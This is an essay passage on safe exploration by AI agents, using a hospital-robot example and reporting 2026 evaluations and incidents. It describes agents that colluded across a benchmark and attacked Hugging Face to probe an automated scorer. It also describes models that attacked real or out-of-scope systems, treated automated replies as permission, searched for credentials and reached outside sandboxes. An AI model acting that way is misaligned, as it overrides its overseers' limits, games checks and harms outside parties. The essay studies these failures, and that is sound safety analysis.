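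Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a *fallback policy* that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also suggest testing the system beforehand by deliberately changing its rewards and observations. The office agent could fall back on last month's weights and notes. For the robot, an old policy may no longer be safe. As Zhou and colleagues observe, going back to an earlier policy doesn't repair a mechanical fault or restore the floor's old friction, so somebody has to keep testing the fallback too.

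Zhou and colleagues want the robot's cost estimates, margins of uncertainty and return paths checked against current conditions after every update or change in the surroundings. They would shrink the set of permitted trials if necessary, and pause physical exploration if no remaining trial has enough evidence to support it.

The hospital's deliveries don't have to stop when the robot pauses exploration. If the only change is a new network, the robot can go back to the old one and its usual routes until the new one passes its tests. But if the hospital has changed the floor polish, the evidence that the usual routes are safe no longer applies either, and the robot should wait in the pharmacy until somebody has measured how far it skids on the new surface.

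## Will more capable agents explore safely without special training?

A more capable robot might not need anybody to measure its skid. It could notice that the floor shines differently, roll half a metre out of the pharmacy, brake gently and work out its new stopping distance. Nobody would have to train it to do this, because sliding into a wall would stop it from making its delivery. If that is right, shields, mentors and blockers are temporary aids for weak learners, and developers will get careful exploration by making agents better at their jobs.

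### Accidents as incompetence

More capable agents might explore safely without special training because an accident usually defeats the agent's own goal. A program that falls into the lava in CoinRun doesn't reach the coin, so whatever makes it better at reaching coins should also make it better at avoiding lava. Alex Ray, one of the creators of Safety Gym, jokes that agents trained with current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. He tentatively expects that, for now, any improvement in how much an agent learns from each experience will also make its exploration safer. For example, an agent might need only ten collisions to learn to avoid walls, instead of a million.

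The same argument can be made mathematically in terms of regret. If a catastrophe would lose more reward than everything else combined, a learner can have low regret only if it avoids catastrophes and still learns what it needs to know. Designing a safe explorer and designing a good learner would then be the same task. The Heaven or Hell example limits this argument, because no learner can reliably choose between two doors that look identical. In practice, though, options usually differ, and a capable agent can investigate before choosing, for example by reading a sign, listening or asking.

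Recent models explore more skilfully than older ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI reported that the successful models formed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Because the models were assigned to break in, the test measured how well they find things out but not how careful they are about what they might damage.

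### Whose accident?

Ray and two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, discussed the capability argument online, using Safety Gym as their main example. Hubinger asked what makes a failure an accident. To an engineer outside the system, any failure that nobody intended is an accident. If the training objective is the standard, an accident is any action that earns a very low reward, but then every failure to cope with a new situation would count. To the agent, an accident is a result it didn't intend and wouldn't endorse afterwards.

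Hubinger thought the last definition made the most sense, although it applies only to agents coherent enough to have intentions. But an agent that avoids mistakes by its own standards is just a capable agent. He concluded that accidental mistakes in this sense are a problem for people who want to build powerful agents and hardly a safety problem.

Shah replied that researchers already take the engineer's point of view and use what the engineer knows to guide training. He cited shielding and the method of Saunders and colleagues, in which a human blocks unsafe actions, and said that none of these algorithms could reasonably be described as improving exploration from the agent's perspective rather than the engineer's. He agreed with Hubinger, however, that the outside definition makes little sense for very powerful systems.

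For a hospital, though, the outside view is the one that matters. A robot that blocks the emergency department's doorway for a minute and still delivers its samples on time has made no mistake by its own standards. In Ray's example of a milder harm, engineers want a robot arm to avoid not only crashing into the table but also movements that wear out its joints over the years. An arm rewarded only for speed will learn to avoid the crash, which slows it down, long before it learns to avoid the wear. The argument from competence covers only accidents that hurt the agent's own score, so how much it leaves out depends on what the score includes.

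### Exploring now for the sake of later

The exchange also relied on Shah's distinction between two kinds of exploration. In *within-episode exploration*, the policy itself looks for information it can use before the current episode ends. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on games with randomly varied settings, so it learned to check how much health a certain monster had in the current game. *Across-episode exploration* gives up reward in the current episode so that the agent can do better in later ones. A policy trained to maximise its reward within one episode has no incentive to do this, so developers have to add it from outside the policy, for example through epsilon-greedy choice.

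A small calculation shows why. Suppose the hospital robot earns 300 points for each delivery and loses one point per second, so a 90-second trip earns 210. It passes an unmarked door and estimates a 30% chance that the door opens onto a corridor that would save 30 seconds on every trip. If the door opens onto something else, such as a store cupboard, the robot will lose 20 seconds turning round. It only needs to look once to find out.

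The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something than if it doesn't. A trial is worth making when this value exceeds the trial's expected cost. If an episode is a single delivery, opening the door gains the robot an average of

$$0.3 \times 30 - 0.7 \times 20 = -5$$

points, so a well-trained policy leaves it shut. If the robot has 1,000 deliveries to make, starting with this one, it can use the corridor every time, and the gain is

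$$0.3 \times 30 \times 1{,}000 - 0.7 \times 20 = 8{,}986$$

points. In a laboratory that resets the robot after each delivery, only a designer's exploration rule would ever open that door.

Hubinger argued that across-episode exploration often works against the reward in the current episode because developers have to force it, and that safe exploration research is an effort to reduce the damage it does. Ray predicted that the boundaries between episodes would be weak and eventually obsolete, since people learn without them. Once they disappear, within-episode and across-episode exploration merge. Hubinger agreed, but thought there would still be a difference between exploration that the training process rewards and exploration that it doesn't.

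Ray's picture fits the deployed robot, which has a thousand deliveries ahead of it and no resets. One learned policy decides both what the robot does and what it tries to find out. In one way this helps the argument from competence, because the robot has its own reasons to open doors and to survive opening them. But engineers lose a convenient way to check it. Hubinger pointed out that if exploration consists of random actions, they can ask separately whether the rest of the policy is safe and whether the surroundings can tolerate an occasional random action. They can't separate those questions when the same learned policy also controls exploration.

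### The same door, counted differently

Now suppose that the 70% chance of finding no corridor includes a 5% chance of finding an open lift shaft instead of a cupboard. If the robot falls in, it loses all 1,000 deliveries, worth 210,000 points, so the expected loss from the shaft is 10,500 points. The expected gain from opening the door drops to −1,513 points, and the robot leaves it shut. The robot doesn't need to be trained to fear lift shafts if it knows that one may be there and can do this calculation.

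The 5% danger might instead be an isolation room, where the robot could give a patient with no immune defences a fatal infection. The robot would lose 20 seconds there, just as it would in a cupboard. Suppose the hospital puts the harm to the patient at a million points, which is far too low because it equals less than twelve days of delivery time.

| The 5% danger | Whose losses count | Expected gain from opening the door | Decision |
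|---|---|---|---|
| Lift shaft | The robot's | −1,513 | Leave it shut |
| Isolation room | The robot's | 8,986 | Open it |
| Isolation room | The robot's and the patient's | −41,014 | Leave it shut |

In the last two rows the robot has the same beliefs and reasons equally well. Its decision reverses only because the calculation now includes the patient's loss.

Greater capability could still protect the patient indirectly. A robot that recognised the hum of the room's air filters would know that no corridor lay behind the door, and would drive past to save 20 seconds. An agent that knows more needs fewer trials, so it does less harm through pointless ones. But this doesn't help when the harmful option is also the useful one. The short cut through the emergency department is faster, so a robot that understands the building better will take it more reliably.

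Designers should make the robot's reward account for the patient, but that requires them to specify harms in advance or train the agent to recognise what people would object to. Greater capability was supposed to make this special preparation unnecessary.

### Finding out that the goal is wrong

Even an agent that explores thoroughly may never investigate whether its goal is the one its designers intended. Hubinger argued that an agent explores to serve the goal it already has, and that this gives it no reason to find out.

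Hubinger's example is an agent trained in mazes where a green arrow marks the end. The designers want it to reach the end, but it has learned to reach the arrow. In a larger maze where the two are in different places, an agent that explores well will find its way around faster, but it won't try both the arrow and the end to see which one people wanted. Its exploration makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger called learning to get around the maze *capability exploration* and testing which goal people wanted *objective exploration*.

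An office agent whose goal has become fast replies might test shorter emails, templates and different times of day. But it would have no reason to test whether the manager cares more about accuracy than speed.

Shah replied that an agent would also explore its objective if it were uncertain about it. Suppose the office agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the manager wants a fast reply and a 10% chance that she wants a careful one. A fast reply is worth 10 if she wants a fast one and −50 if she wants a careful one, while a careful reply is worth 6 either way. Asking her first reduces the value of the reply by 1.

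| Agent's belief that she wants speed | Reply fast | Reply carefully | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 6 | 8.96 |
| 90% | 4 | 6 | 8.6 |

At 90%, asking is clearly best, and the agent asks because the value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. Shah thought designers need extra restraints on exploration only if the agent can't do such calculations properly. People could also volunteer the information so that the agent doesn't have to find it out.

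But at 99% the agent no longer asks, although it still assigns some probability to being wrong. Shah acknowledged that his answer assumes a well-specified range of possible objectives with a probability for each, and that without one there is no proper way to explore them. Hubinger answered that this leaves most of the problem unsolved. He thought it unclear what an agent that valued such information would look like, how developers could produce one, or how they could verify that they had. Even then, somebody would have to choose the agent's starting probabilities. The same is true of inverse reward design, in which the agent treats its written objective as evidence of the intended one.

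Hubinger suggested that developers would need something more, such as an agent that doesn't mind having its objective changed and looks for information that would help people change it. Being good at deliveries or email doesn't produce that disposition, and an agent confident in its goal would, if anything, treat a change of goal as a setback.

### Exploring the scorer

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most detailed case so far of capable agents exploring for reasons of their own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

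OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those then joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its problems can't be solved in the way the instructions require. The agents looked for another way to pass, which meant working out how the automated scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers.

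Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. One agent that recruited volunteers argued that the volunteer had no score left to lose, while the result could save hundreds. The agent was weighing the value of information much as the robot did, but it considered the losses of every agent in the group and not those of Hugging Face.

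These experiments weaken the argument from competence, which relies on an agent avoiding accidents that would end its own work. When many copies pursue the same goal, losing one does little harm to the group, and the group may gain by sending some copies into danger. A company that runs fifty copies of the office agent therefore can't count on each copy being careful in order to finish its own task.

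The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how each of them had reached its answer, and they put great effort into getting round that check. But this mistake doesn't explain why they attacked another company. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they believed it would be broadly useful to the other agents, whom they were generally inclined to help.

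The investigators spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They found several errors in its work and expect that others remain. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so the case is weaker evidence about the agents that customers use.

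### Error or disregard

Greater capability should reduce the harm an agent does through incompetence, because the agent will get the facts wrong less often. But an agent can also have the facts right and go ahead anyway. Greater capability does not by itself prevent this disregard, and it may make an agent that disregards a rule more effective.

Real cases can mix the two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three in which Claude models entered real systems during supposed simulations. A model that believed it was in a simulation made an error that better judgement might have prevented. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, so a mistaken belief does not explain its behaviour.

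One way to tell them apart is to supply the missing fact and see whether the behaviour changes. AISI did something close to this with GPT-6 Astra. It simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and counted how often models attacked software projects outside the assignment. The filters that normally block such activity were off, and the models could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attacks in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

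More capable models more often completed an attack nobody had requested. This contradicts the simplest version of the argument from competence, but the figures reflect both willingness and ability. A weaker model may have tried and failed, in which case part of the increase reflects only Astra's greater ability to complete an attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports AISI tests in which Astra carried out malicious actions of this kind in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. So in most of those 60 runs, the model seems to have taken the lack of a prohibition as permission. That is closer to misjudging what people want than to defying them, but it is still a serious failure.

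The remaining cases are harder to excuse. In a sample of runs especially likely to go out of bounds, Astra considered the limits of its assignment in its reasoning every time, and still often exceeded them. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. In reply, it got an automated instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had worked out that a person probably hadn't written it. An office agent that did the same could take a supplier's out-of-office message as permission to email the medical records.

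### Better conduct, and where it came from

Other tests gave the opposite result. OpenAI tested the same two models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing so that mistakes were more likely. It also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

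| OpenAI's measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Tried to get round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Serious flags in coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra, the more capable model, took fewer destructive actions, as we would expect if greater competence makes agents safer. However, its coding runs triggered more flags for searching for credentials.

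But OpenAI says it trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. The training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Instructions made a difference as well. When OpenAI showed Sol the written approval policy, Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% and its destructive actions fell to zero, without any change in capability.

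Anthropic's results can be read in the same two ways. Its Siren test gives Claude routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful just outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while later models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. The article suggests that smarter models may be safer because they think the choice through before acting. But Anthropic attributes the improvement to extra training against breaking rules, and one of the researchers who built the test said this training could be a main reason.

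Siren also reports that recent Claude models reached, tried to reach or looked for things outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate of reaching or looking outside it dropped to about 2% or less. For exploration, this rate matters more than the rate of misuse, because an office agent that opens medical records to see whether they contain anything useful has already read them, even if it never uses them.

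A more capable model doesn't necessarily make its developer more confident that it is safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the company's most capable model at the time, yet raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, so the higher rating doesn't mean the newer model behaved worse than the old one.

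Milder cases occur outside cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company found minimal real-world effects, but submitting a form is a small, irreversible step that an agent can take while trying to learn how something works.

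### What the tests leave out

None of these figures separates the effect of capability from the effect of training, because developers changed both between models. A fair test of the argument from competence would compare models of different ability that had received the same safety training, or none. The fall in Astra's destructive actions and the rise in its out-of-scope attacks could each have several causes.

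Most of the tests are also simulations, and the models can often tell. OpenAI found signs that Astra suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found such signs in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Bad results are also hard to interpret, since a model that attacks a target because it has correctly identified it as fake might leave a real one alone, though Anthropic's incidents show that it is risky to assume so.

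The rates aren't everyday frequencies either. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) makes this point about Siren, which used scenarios designed to tempt the models and ran without the usual product safeguards. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, which is closer to ordinary use, Astra's 34 serious flags amount to one in about 1,600 tasks. At that rate, an office agent that did 100 tasks a day would do something its user strongly objected to about once every 16 days.

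A more important gap for exploration is that every task in OpenAI's simulated workplaces had a safe way to finish it, so an agent that knew its job could succeed without trying anything risky. Exploration becomes dangerous when the known methods fail, which is when the worst conduct on record occurred. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly had impossible tasks. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports a similar pattern in a separate AISI exercise that reached real people. AISI had made the tasks hard, and misconfigurations sometimes led agents to the false belief that no permitted solution existed. In AISI's words, "the agent kept searching for a way through". This persistence is part of what makes an agent capable, and developers reward it during training because it solves problems.

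Finally, the tests study agents that don't learn from one run to the next. In the coding replay, OpenAI kept each earlier conversation fixed and generated only the last turn, so nothing the model did could influence its later behaviour. A continual learner's behaviour does depend on its past successes. Suppose the office agent meets 100 access restrictions, responds as Astra did to warnings, and succeeds whenever it looks for a way round. It stops 81 times without finishing the job and gets round the restriction the other 19 times. If it takes notes on what got jobs done, every success in those notes is a workaround. A test on release day would measure the 19% workaround rate but couldn't show what the rate would be a month later.
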